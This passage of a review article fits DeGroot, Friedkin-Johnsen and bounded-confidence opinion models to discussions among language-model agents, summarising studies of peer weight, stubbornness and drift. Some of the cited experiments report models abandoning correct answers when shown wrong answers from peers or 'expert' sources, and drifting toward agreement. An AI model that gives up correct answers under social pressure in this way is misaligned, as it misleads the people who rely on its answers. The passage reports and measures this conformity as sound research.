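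The wording of a message also changed the outcome, an effect that fixed weights cannot represent. Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 agents with the interpolated rule. With Qwen2.5-3B's rule, the final average credence was 0.30 when agents claimed to be certain of their estimates and 0.61 when they claimed to be guessing.

The paper's title refers to another result of these simulations, that how well connected a network was explained essentially none of the variation in the final average. This is weaker evidence against DeGroot's equation than it sounds. When opinions are scattered at random over a large connected network, the equation itself predicts a final average near the starting average, and connectivity mainly determines how fast the group gets there. The result is therefore compatible with the halving times that Yazici and colleagues found. (Dhayalkar also writes λ₂ for a network's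 algebraic connectivity, which is larger in networks that are harder to split, and not for the second eigenvalue of W.)

The starting opinions had little effect on the final ones in most models, which does contradict the equation. If a group averages, raising its starting average by 0.1 should raise its final average by about 0.1. In the simulations, the same increase raised the final average by almost nothing for Llama and the two smallest Qwen models, and by 0.017 to 0.049 for four of the others. Only Qwen2.5-3B behaved roughly as the equation predicts.

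### Changing what a neighbour says

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, estimated the peer weight using a method that constant drift doesn't distort. Yang varied a neighbour's stated opinion between 0 and 100, kept the rest of the prompt fixed, and fitted a straight line to the model's responses. The line's slope, which Yang calls the coupling gain, is 0 for a model that ignores its neighbour and 1 for a model that fully adopts the neighbour's opinion. In the common equation, the slope is p because the terms for the model's current, first and default stances don't depend on the neighbour's opinion.

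| Model | Coupling gain |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 |

The estimates were precise, with confidence intervals less than 0.025 wide, and rewording the prompt didn't change them. Yang also gave each model a strong opinion and a hostile neighbour. All five either moved toward the neighbour or stayed where they were, so none showed repulsion. These models are much larger than Dhayalkar's, and either the models or the method could explain the different results.

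A peer weight measured with one neighbour does not predict the weight in a group. Claude's coupling gain rose from 0.15 with one neighbour to 0.42 with five who gave numbers, and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.18 to 0.67. When the neighbours wrote arguments instead, Claude and GPT-5.5 moved about a fifth of the way toward the group, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen hardly moved. Yang also had groups of six agents argue in free text for four rounds. The Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended with spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points out of 100, while the other three groups still had spreads of 59 to 76 points.

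Convergence, the safest of DeGroot's predictions, failed for three of the five models, most clearly for DeepSeek. Its coupling gain for a single neighbour's written argument was 0.27, and with that peer weight, averaging among six agents would have cut disagreement to about a fifth in four rounds. Yang points out that a model that simply adds up neighbours' influence cannot describe an agent that responds to one neighbour but ignores a group that agrees. Across 16 language models, the more strongly a group's written arguments pulled an agent, the less disagreement remained at the end of a discussion (r = -0.70), so forecasting a group requires measuring peer weight in a group. The agents in the earlier Gemini experiments may have converged because their prompts told them how much weight to give to others.

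Yang's experiments also include cases in which averaging correctly predicted the meeting point. When groups that stated opinions as numbers discussed remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, their final average was within 1.5 points of the starting average in all four models tested. On the claim that the Earth is flat, however, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups finished about 46 points below their starting average, while Gemini groups finished almost exactly where they began. Averaging can therefore describe groups of the same language model well on one question and fail on another.

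### Whether it matters that somebody said it

Yang tested whether models respond to other participants as participants, as the terms "peer weight" and "social power" suggest, or to any relevant number in the context window. Replacing the neighbour's opinion with an impersonal number barely changed the coupling gain, which went from 0.47 to 0.50 for DeepSeek and from 0.11 to 0.09 for Claude.

But not every number has this effect. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models factual questions with numerical answers after showing them a figure that was 1.5 times too high or too low. Some prompts attributed the figure to an unrelated random-number generator and others to a reliable reference source. Jhang's index is 0 if the figure doesn't change a model's estimate and 1 if the estimate moves in full proportion to it. For figures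 attributed to the random-number generator, the index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b, but 0.946 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The stronger models' estimates may have moved less partly because these models could already answer the questions, which would weaken the effect of any figure, whatever its source. In Jhang's preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol answered many of the questions correctly.

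*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) made the most direct comparison, using six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, saw six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, and then answered again. Hu and Qu varied only the apparent source of the lines and counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
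|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer asserted | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer from numbered people ("Person 1") | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer with no source | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from named peers in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when no speaker was given, and numbered people were slightly less persuasive than no source. The expert panel did increase the effect. Similarly, *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared answers attributed to friends, human experts and other language models, and found that the experts moved models most.

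In a further test on two of the models, Hu and Qu kept the six lines identical and changed only a short prefix describing their source. The models abandoned 91.5% of their correct answers when the source was a person, 98.9% when it was a retrieved reference, and 52.0% when it was an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence and that its source affects how much it counts. If so, an entry in W measures how credible a message looks to the model reading it, and a document or search result in the context window can have a weight, as another agent can.

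## Stubbornness: the Friedkin-Johnsen model

DeGroot's equation predicts that a connected group will eventually agree, but three of the five models Yang tested were still far apart after four rounds of argument. The Friedkin-Johnsen model allows disagreement to last. In each round, a participant averages the current stances as in the DeGroot model, then mixes in some of its own first stance:

x_i(t+1) = (1 - s_i)·[w_i1·x_1(t) + ... + w_in·x_n(t)] + s_i·x_i(0)

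Each participant has its own stubbornness s_i between 0 and 1. At 0 the participant follows DeGroot's rule, and at 1 it never moves. In the terms of the common equation, a = (1 - s_i)·w_ii, p = (1 - s_i)(1 - w_ii) and d = 0. For the whole group, let S be the matrix with the stubbornness values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

x(t+1) = (I - S) W x(t) + S x(0)

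### The resting point

A resting point x* is a set of stances that another round of discussion doesn't change. Putting x* in place of both x(t) and x(t+1) gives x* = (I - S) W x* + S x(0), and solving for x* gives

x* = V x(0), where V = (I - (I - S) W)⁻¹ S

Parsegov and colleagues proved that a group always settles at this point if every participant either is stubborn or hears a stubborn participant, directly or through other participants. If influence can travel from anyone to anyone, one participant with s above 0 is enough. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) also uses this condition.

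No entry of V is negative and each row sums to 1, so every final stance is a weighted average of first stances. The entry v_ij is the weight of participant j's first stance in participant i's final one. Friedkin used the average of column j to measure j's influence, which extends French's social power to groups that never agree. If everyone has the same stubbornness, close to 0, this measure is close to the position weights of the DeGroot model. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* explains that with a shared stubbornness of 0.15 and web pages in place of people, this measure is PageRank, the score Google used to rank pages.

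The simplest case has two participants with first stances of 1 and 0 and the same stubbornness s. Apart from their stubbornness, each copies the other completely. At the resting point,

x_1 = (1 - s)·x_2 + s and x_2 = (1 - s)·x_1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x_1 = (1 - s)²·x_1 + s, so x_1 = 1/(2 - s) and x_2 = (1 - s)/(2 - s). The lasting gap between them is

x_1 - x_2 = s/(2 - s)

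With s = 0.2, the two swap sides at first, as they would without stubbornness, moving to 0.2 and 0.8 and then to 0.84 and 0.16. The swings shrink by a fifth every round, and the two settle at 0.556 and 0.444, a gap of 0.11. With s = 0.5, the gap is 0.33.

### One stubborn participant

If exactly one participant is stubborn and its influence reaches all the others, everyone ends at that participant's first stance. This follows from the formula for V, in which multiplying by S on the right turns the column of every participant with zero stubbornness into zeros. Only the stubborn participant's column is left, and since each row must sum to 1, every entry in that column is 1.

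The stubbornness can be very small, because its size affects only how long the process takes. The group of three from the DeGroot example converged on 0.125. If A, which started at 1, has a stubbornness of 0.1, all three end at 1 instead. After five rounds, though, they are only at 0.32, 0.19 and 0.13, and the remaining distance to 1 eventually halves about every 29 rounds. A five-round debate between language models would end long before the group got close to 1.

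*Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves a similar result for the case where one participant's opinion never changes, including when opinions are random yes-or-no variables.

Lasting disagreement therefore requires at least two stubborn participants with different first stances. Parsegov and colleagues give an example with four people, using weights that earlier researchers reconstructed from experiments with a small group. The third person ignores everyone else. If the four start at -1, -0.2, 0.6 and 1 and only the third is stubborn, they all end at 0.6. In the reconstructed model, the other three have stubbornness of 0.22, 0.215 and 0.286, and from the same start the group settles at about 0.17, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.67.

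### Other reasons for not moving

A high self-weight can look like stubbornness in a short conversation, but it only slows a model's movement and doesn't limit how far the model moves. Suppose two language models start at 0 and each talk with a user who stays at 1. The first has a = 0.9, p = 0.1 and s = 0. The second has a = 0.4, p = 0.25 and s = 0.35. After five rounds both are at 0.41. After 20 rounds the first has reached 0.88 and is still moving, while the second has stopped at 0.42.

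With only one revision, a and s can't be separated, because the current stance is also the first stance. The equation becomes x(1) = (a + s)·x(0) + p·x̄(0), so the data determine only the sum a + s. Friedkin and Johnsen's early work avoided this problem by assuming that s_i equals w_ii. The tutorial drops this assumption because the opinion that keeps pulling a person back may come from the media or another outside source instead of the person's own first stance.

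*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* shows how even a firmly held opinion can eventually change. Its program stores each agent's belief as an amount of evidence for and against a claim. An agent starts with κ units of evidence, more if its opinion is firmer, and each comment it hears adds one unit. Under exact Bayesian updating, the initial belief has a weight of κ/(κ + t) after t comments. For κ = 16, this weight is one half after 16 comments and under 5% after 320.

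The researchers then made the program discount accumulated evidence by 30% at each comment, but not the starting amount. This gives the first belief a permanent weight, equivalent to s = 0.83 for κ = 16 and s = 0.23 for κ = 1. They put firm agents at the two extremes and persuadable ones between them. Disagreement lasted, and the final beliefs closely matched the Friedkin-Johnsen resting point for all four language models (R² from 0.93 to 0.99). When they turned off the discounting for one model, GPT-5.4 mini, the same group came close to consensus.

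A default stance also resists persuasion, but it doesn't depend on the model's first answer. A researcher can tell the two apart by starting the same model on opposite sides of the issue. The table shows where the model would end up after a long conversation with someone whose opinion stays at 0.

| Weights | Final stance, starting at -0.8 | Final stance, starting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, p = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
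| a = 0.8, p = 0.1, s = 0.1 | -0.4 | 0.4 |
| a = 0.8, p = 0.1, d = 0.1, with b = 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

This test isn't available if the model chooses its own first stance, because that stance will probably be close to its default, and both pulls will then be toward the same position.

Finally, a model may keep its answer because it has good reasons for it. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 0.8·0.3/(0.8·0.3 + 0.2·0.7) = 0.63. It should still keep its answer, but a record of answers alone would not show the drop in confidence.

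In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that a language model resisted changing its answer more than good reasons can explain. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy and asked for a final answer. In half the conditions, they replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx". Gemma changed its mind 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% when it could. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The visible answer contained no new evidence about the city, so seeing it shouldn't have made a difference.

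Gemma also departed from Bayes' rule when its answer was hidden. Opposing advice then moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes.

The pull of a visible answer also depends on whether the answer is plausible. In another task, Gemma picked the even number from a pair, which it could do without error. It changed its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, but changed a wrong answer displayed as its own 74.5% of the time. A constant s cannot represent this difference. The experiments also had only one revision, so they measured a + s rather than stubbornness alone.

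*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of other participants' reasons from the effect of their answers. It used exam questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed, giving 5,200 pairs of agent and question. In 37% of pairs, the agent changed its answer when merely asked to reconsider. In 960 of the remaining 3,277 pairs, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers alone. In another 487, it switched only when it also saw the peers' reasoning, so an experiment that showed only answers would have counted it as stubborn. Reasoning for wrong answers also persuaded agents. Of these 487 changes, 146 were from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another.

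### Models with assigned opinions

Researchers can separate a model's first stance from its default stance by assigning it a different view. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) did this with six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. Groups of six agents played Korean citizens and debated environmental and family policy for three rounds. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent to choose between two positions and kept the answers out of the debate.

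In one version, the agents' starting positions were based on public opinion surveys instead of their own answers. When the debate did not state these positions, about half the agents changed sides. With every model, far fewer did when a single line restated the agent's position. Having the agent argue for its position in an opening speech reduced switching no more than the single line did.

The stated position had this effect through the agent's own words. Agents began changing sides again when the researchers removed the agents' own turns from the context of the private question, but not when they removed the turns of a peer on the same side. For these models, a first stance has a lasting influence if the model can read it as something it has said, and much less otherwise.

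Where the positions were unstated, the results contradict the Friedkin-Johnsen model. On six of seven questions, GPT-6 Sol groups ended with a similar split whether they had started entirely on one side, entirely on the other, or evenly divided. Under the model, opinions are averages of the members' first stances, so no one in a group that starts entirely on one side could end on the other. For five of the six models tested, groups also ended in nearly the same place even when each agent saw only its own earlier turns. A pull toward a default stance would explain both results.

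Restating an assigned view does not always preserve it. Probine and colleagues restated the assigned view before every post, but the weight they fitted on the first stance was never above 0.04.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found a similar pattern with political roles. Agents assigned Republican views consistently moved toward Democrat positions, while agents assigned Democrat or neutral views mostly stayed where they were. A Friedkin-Johnsen model could fit this by making the Democrat agents more stubborn than the Republican ones. But the pattern also appeared when all three agents ran on the same language model, and a single default stance near the Democrat position would explain it without assigning different levels of stubbornness to copies of one model.

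Other patterns are harder to classify. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift toward neutrality as both supporters and opposers. Either ordinary averaging with an opponent or a neutral default could cause this. Grok stayed strongly supportive as a supporter, which fits either a stubborn model or one that supports the claims by default.

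### Five agents discuss Noah

He and colleagues estimated stubbornness directly from their 20-round discussions of the invented Noah. All five agents in a group ran on the same language model. The researchers gave each agent a different stance, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and mentioned it only in the prompt for the first message. In each later round, an agent read the others' messages and wrote a new one of under 100 words. The prompt told it to "combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which is close to an instruction to average.

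They ran the discussions under two conditions. In the DeGroot condition, an agent saw its own message from the previous round and the others' current messages. In the Friedkin-Johnsen condition, its first message also stayed in the prompt throughout. They then chose the weights that gave the smallest total error in predicting each round's sentiment scores from those of the round before.

| Language model | Total error, DeGroot condition | Total error, Friedkin-Johnsen condition | Average susceptibility (1 - s) | Average stubbornness (s) |
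|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.328 | 0.567 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.009 | 0.115 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.107 | 0.277 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.468 | 0.978 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Large | 1.103 | 1.653 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All five models were highly susceptible. In a group that gives everyone equal weight, the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts that the spread of opinions will shrink to a fraction s of its original size. By these estimates, a GPT-4o mini group would keep about 18% of its initial disagreement and a Mistral Large group about 2%.

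The errors are larger in the Friedkin-Johnsen condition for every model. As He and colleagues point out, the two columns come from different discussions with different prompts, so they don't show which equation is better. On the same data, the Friedkin-Johnsen equation can never fit worse than DeGroot's, which is its special case with s = 0. Fitting both equations to both sets of discussions would have shown which is better.

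The design also partly built in the effect it was meant to measure. Keeping an agent's first message in its prompt meant that the message could influence every later round, and s measures how much the agent used it. In the DeGroot condition, the first message disappeared after one round. The agents had no other record of a stance on an invented person, so the first message could hardly have a lasting influence. The estimates are best read as the effect of a reminder, which was fairly weak.

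He and colleagues also ran a mixed group, with one agent from each language model. The table gives each agent's initial stance, its stubbornness, and the weight w_ii on its own stance in the average.

| Agent | Assigned first stance | Stubbornness (s) | Weight on itself (w_ii) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | strongly positive | 0 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | positive | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 | neutral | 0 | 0.29 |
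| Mistral Large | negative | 0.139 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 | strongly negative | 0 | 0.69 |

Mistral Large was the least stubborn model among copies of itself but the most stubborn in the mixed group, while GPT-4o mini went from the most stubborn to hardly stubborn at all. Stubbornness estimated in one group therefore doesn't seem to carry over to another. He and colleagues warn that the mixed-group result depends on which model received which stance, and they report only one assignment of stances.

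The paper also describes Llama 3.3 as holding on to its strongly negative position. In the fitted equation, though, Llama has a high self-weight and no stubbornness, so it changes its opinion slowly but is not permanently pulled back toward its first stance. Mistral Large is the only agent with more than negligible stubbornness, and its influence reaches all the others. If the discussion had continued with these weights, all five agents would have ended very close to Mistral Large's first stance.

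### Agents that remember recent opinions

A prompt can also contain an agent's recent opinions instead of its first one. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) had 18 agents decide whether an item should receive full, partial or no funding. In each of 90 rounds, two randomly chosen agents read each other's opinions and updated their own. Agents without memory saw only their current opinion and the other agent's. Agents with memory also saw their own opinions from their previous two interactions.

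Memory made the agents less willing to compromise. In one setting, 16 of 18 Llama 3 agents started in favour of full funding for an item described only as "Thing A". Without memory, an average of 7% of agents favoured full funding at the end and 93% favoured partial funding. With memory, 28% still favoured full funding, although this varied a lot between runs. Agents that had to choose from the three options also agreed less often. Of the 63 settings that began with disagreement, the share in which all 20 runs ended in agreement on partial funding fell from 83% to 67% for Llama 3 and from 97% to 73% for Mistral 7B.

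Cisneros-Velarde suggests that the agents try to stay consistent with what they said before, and both models did refer to their earlier opinions when justifying new ones. In the equation, however, stubbornness is a pull toward an agent's first opinion, which soon dropped out of the agent's memory because each agent took part in ten interactions on average. A pull toward recent opinions acts more like self-weight, slowing change but shifting as the agent's opinion shifts. Consistency was also not the only source of resistance, since Llama 3 agents without memory sometimes refused to compromise because, they said, the other agent had given no compelling reason.

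### Predicting new discussions

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that the Friedkin-Johnsen model closely matches the behaviour of deliberating agents across various networks. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* reports a less favourable result for groups of three agents diagnosing diseases from lists of symptoms. Over five rounds, each agent revised its answer after seeing its own previous answer and one neighbour's. The researchers fitted the model's equations to some discussions of a case and used them to predict the round-to-round changes in another discussion of the same case.

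On the discussions used for fitting, the Friedkin-Johnsen equation explained 30 to 37% of the variation in these changes, compared with 12 to 30% for DeGroot's. On new discussions it had no advantage. It explained 4% for Llama 3.1 70B, 10% for Qwen3 32B and 12% for gpt-oss-20b, while DeGroot's explained 5%, 10% and 13%. Estimating the point each agent is pulled back toward, instead of fixing it at the agent's first stance, raised the figure for Llama to 44%. Predictions for the other two models did not improve, and those for gpt-oss-20b became much worse.

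The researchers say this challenges He and colleagues' conclusion that language models largely follow the Friedkin-Johnsen equation. They argue that the equation works only for models whose own belief happens to match their first answer. The two studies may conflict less than this suggests, because the models had little prior belief about Noah to return to, and He and colleagues kept the first message visible.

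## Bounded confidence: whether distant opinions are ignored

In bounded-confidence models, a group can stay divided even if no participant is stubborn, because each one averages only the stances within ε of its own.

In the Hegselmann-Krause model, everyone updates at once. Each participant moves to the plain average of all stances within ε, including its own:

x_i(t+1) = (1/n_i)·Σ x_j(t), summed over every j with |x_i(t) - x_j(t)| ≤ ε

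Here n_i is the number of stances in range. In the common equation, s and d are zero, a = 1/n_i and p = 1 - 1/n_i, so the weights change whenever someone enters or leaves the range.

In the Deffuant model, two randomly chosen participants meet at each step. If their stances differ by more than ε, nothing happens. Otherwise each moves a fraction μ of the way toward the other:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + μ·(x_j(t) - x_i(t)), and the same for j with i and j exchanged

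With μ = 0.5, the two agents meet halfway. Lorenz (2007) notes in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* that, in the basic model, μ affects only how long the group takes to settle.

### Four participants and two bounds

Suppose A, B, C and D start at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule.

| Bound | Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
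| ε = 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| ε = 0.25 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ε = 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.65 |
| ε = 0.5 | 2 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.356 |

With ε = 0.25, D hears nobody and never moves, while the other three agree on 0.2. With ε = 0.5, C and D hear each other, so C moves up and D moves down. After one round all four are within 0.45 of each other, so in the next round each agent averages all four opinions. They agree on 0.356, slightly below their starting average of 0.375, because A and B did not hear D in the first round.

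C and D start exactly 0.5 apart, so this consensus depends on counting a distance equal to ε as within range, as Lorenz does. Some authors require the distance to be less than ε, in which case C would never hear D, and the group would split into 0.2 and 0.9 again.

Under the Deffuant rule with ε = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the outcome depends on the order in which people meet. If A and C meet first, both move to 0.2, where B already is, and D stays 0.7 away permanently. If C meets D before B meets C, and A meets B after that, all four end up within 0.44 of each other and eventually agree on 0.375. That is the group's starting average, which doesn't change when two people move equally far toward each other.

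In a Hegselmann-Krause group, a gap wider than ε between neighbouring stances never closes. The participant just below the gap hears only stances equal to or lower than its own, so it can't move up, and the one just above can't move down. Li (2024), in *A Straightforward Proof of the Critical Value in the Hegselmann-Krause Model*, uses this fact to study groups whose starting opinions are spread at random between 0 and 1. If ε is at least 0.5, or at least 1 on the scale from -1 to 1, the probability of consensus approaches 1 as the group grows. Smaller bounds can leave several groups. In simulations of the Deffuant model, *The charm of independent voters* (2025) typically finds two groups for ε between 0.18 and 0.27 on the scale from 0 to 1, and shows three for ε = 0.15.

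### Influence that fades with distance

A language model is unlikely to have a sharp cut-off at which a slightly more distant opinion suddenly stops counting. Probine and colleagues therefore use a smooth version, in which a peer's weight falls exponentially with distance at a rate γ:

w_ij = A_ij·exp(-γ|x_i - x_j|) / Σ_k A_ik·exp(-γ|x_i - x_k|)

A_ij is the rate at which agent i sees agent j's posts, and the sum runs over all of i's neighbours. The average x̄ in the common equation then becomes Σ w_ij·x_j. Distance between opinions has no effect on influence when γ = 0, while at γ = 1.4 a peer's influence halves with about every 0.5 of distance.

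The formula divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so γ only determines how an agent splits its peer weight p among its neighbours. An agent with a single neighbour gives that neighbour all of p, however far apart their opinions are. In a bounded-confidence model, the same agent wouldn't move if its neighbour's opinion were out of range. A large γ therefore means that an agent with several neighbours gives more weight to the nearer opinions, not that it ignores distant ones.

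*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) describes a version closer to the original bound, in which influence is

1 / (1 + exp(k·(D² - r²)))

where D is the distance, r the confidence radius and k the sharpness of the cut-off. With r = 0.5 and k = 20, influence is 0.96 at a distance of 0.3 and 0.01 at a distance of 0.7. A large k approximates the hard bound, and a k close to zero makes influence nearly the same at every distance.

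### Looking for a bound in groups of agents

An early result favoured the hard bound. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) asked whether language-model agents carry out the social behaviour that experimenters intend. According to Probine and colleagues' summary, they found that the Hegselmann-Krause equation fits single updates well. This doesn't establish that separate groups would stay separate over many rounds, because small errors accumulate.

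Researchers can also deliberately produce something like a confidence bound. Chuang and colleagues did this by telling their ChatGPT agents to dismiss contrary information, and they point out that the resulting fragmentation matches earlier simulations with classical equations. The result shows that a language model can play someone who dismisses opposing views, but not that it does so without being told to.

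Probine and colleagues fitted γ to groups of 30 agents that had no such instruction. The table gives γ for each language model and topic, with the fitted peer weight p in brackets.

| Language model | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 (0.08) | 0.34 (0.16) | 4.40 (0.02) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0 (0.02) | 0 (0.004) | 75 (0.04) |
| Qwen3 | 1.16 (0.10) | 0.71 (0.05) | 2.65 (0.17) |

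The estimates of γ range from 0 to 75, the highest value the researchers tried, but γ hardly affects the fit. When they varied it over the full range for three of the nine pairs, the error changed by at most about a percent. The estimate of 75 is for Llama 3.1, and it describes how the model divides a total weight of only 0.04 among its peers.

Distance weighting cut the error in predicting a new group's average opinion by up to 15% when the equation had no default stance. It changed that error by no more than about 2% in either direction when the equation included one, so it had probably been making up for the missing default stance.

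However, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of distance. Before writing a post, an agent read up to ten of its neighbours' earlier posts, chosen at random. The equation includes the neighbours' current stances but not which posts the agent read. An agent that didn't move toward a distant neighbour may therefore have disregarded that neighbour's post or never seen it.

The small peer weights make the effect even harder to detect. Suppose an agent at 0.6 has neighbours at 0.8, 0.4, 0 and -0.4. Their plain average is 0.2, and with γ = 1.4 their weighted average is 0.37. Gemma's peer weight on climate change is 0.08, so this difference changes the agent's next stance by only 0.014, far less than the equation's typical error of about 0.17 in predicting one of these stances.

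In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had every agent read every statement, which removed the uncertainty about exposure. Groups of ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds and answered a six-item questionnaire after each round. The researchers then compared several equations using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

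Five language models had a clear best equation, and it was not bounded confidence for any of them. The Friedkin-Johnsen model was best for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a pull toward a common point was best for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a pull toward the two extremes was best for Claude Sonnet 5. This counts against bounded confidence as a complete account of these discussions, but distance between opinions could still have a smaller effect, since the researchers didn't report testing an equation that combined a bound with stubbornness.

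In another condition, each agent named the peers it took seriously, based only on what they had written, and heard only those peers from then on. The second column of the table is the average distance in opinion between an agent and the peers it dropped, minus the average distance to those it kept. The other two columns give the final standard deviation of opinions, which started at 0.47.

| Language model | Extra distance to dropped peers | Final spread, hearing everyone | Final spread, hearing chosen peers |
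|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.49 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.17 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -0.01 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | -0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

GPT-4.1 comes closest to bounded confidence, because its agents dropped distant peers and stayed further apart as a result. But part of their disagreement arose without any discussion, since their spread grew to 0.60 when they just answered the questionnaire repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 5 agents also dropped distant peers, but their groups ended slightly closer together than when every agent heard all the others.

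Choosing whom to hear also differs from discounting a message after reading it. An agent may choose like-minded peers because their arguments seem better to it, rather than because their opinions are close to its own.

Separate groups of opinions are therefore weak evidence for a bound. He and colleagues describe influence in one of their mixed discussions of Noah as "proximity-driven", with agents at the extremes interacting selectively. But they assigned stances to models in only one way, so we can't tell whether two agents influenced each other because their opinions were close or because of how those two models respond to each other.

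### Direction instead of distance

Both bounded-confidence rules treat a peer whose opinion is 0.5 above a participant's the same as one whose opinion is 0.5 below. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues found in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* that language models treat the two differently. They chose a question without a factual answer, the Ship of Theseus: if a crew replaces every part of a ship during a voyage, is it still the same ship? In some simulations, the agents discussed the statement that it is the same ship, and in others the statement that it is a different one.

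Each simulation had 140 agents running on the same model, either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. Their opinions ranged from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each encounter, one agent argued for its opinion and a second replied that it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. Accepting moved the second agent's opinion one point toward the first agent's, and rejecting moved it one point away.

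Mistral agents accepted an argument more than 60% of the time when its author agreed with the statement more than they did. When the author agreed less, acceptance fell to as low as 20%. The difference was smaller for Llama agents, but they too accepted arguments more often the more the author agreed with the statement relative to them. Starting from evenly spread opinions, Mistral populations came to agree with whichever statement they discussed, either that the ship was the same or that it was different, even though the two contradict each other. Llama populations agreed that the ship was the same and mildly disagreed that it was different.

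A symmetric bound cannot produce this pattern. If we replace every opinion with its opposite, all the distances stay the same, so a rule based only on distance must treat the two ends of the scale alike. A population that starts evenly spread would be as likely to end in disagreement as in agreement. A negative k in the sigmoid formula makes influence grow with distance, but it can't produce the pattern either, because influence grows equally in both directions.

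Separate bounds for higher and lower opinions would help, and *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has them. Suppose two participants start at 0 and 0.4, and each averages in opinions up to 0.5 above its own but only up to 0.1 below. The lower participant moves to 0.2 and then 0.3, while the upper one stays at 0.4. The two are then close enough for the upper one to average in the lower one's opinion, and they agree on 0.35. If both had averaged from the start, they would have agreed on 0.2. But separate bounds don't explain why the agents accepted arguments more readily from authors further above them, or why they moved away from authors below them.

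The preprint's results section rules out bounded confidence, but its conclusion says that Llama agents show a form of it. The abstract of the published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), says that the agents show neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement.

The asymmetry may come from a general pull toward agreeing with statements, like the one Brockers and colleagues include in their equation, rather than from selective listening. Such a pull would add to the influence of a peer who agrees more and work against that of a peer who agrees less. The procedure also adds to the drift toward agreement, because a neutral agent that rejects a disagreeing peer's argument moves toward agreement even if it meant to stay neutral. The prompt was also confusing, because it offered "IGNORE" as a way for an agent to ignore its *own* original opinion, but the program recorded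 that reply as no change.

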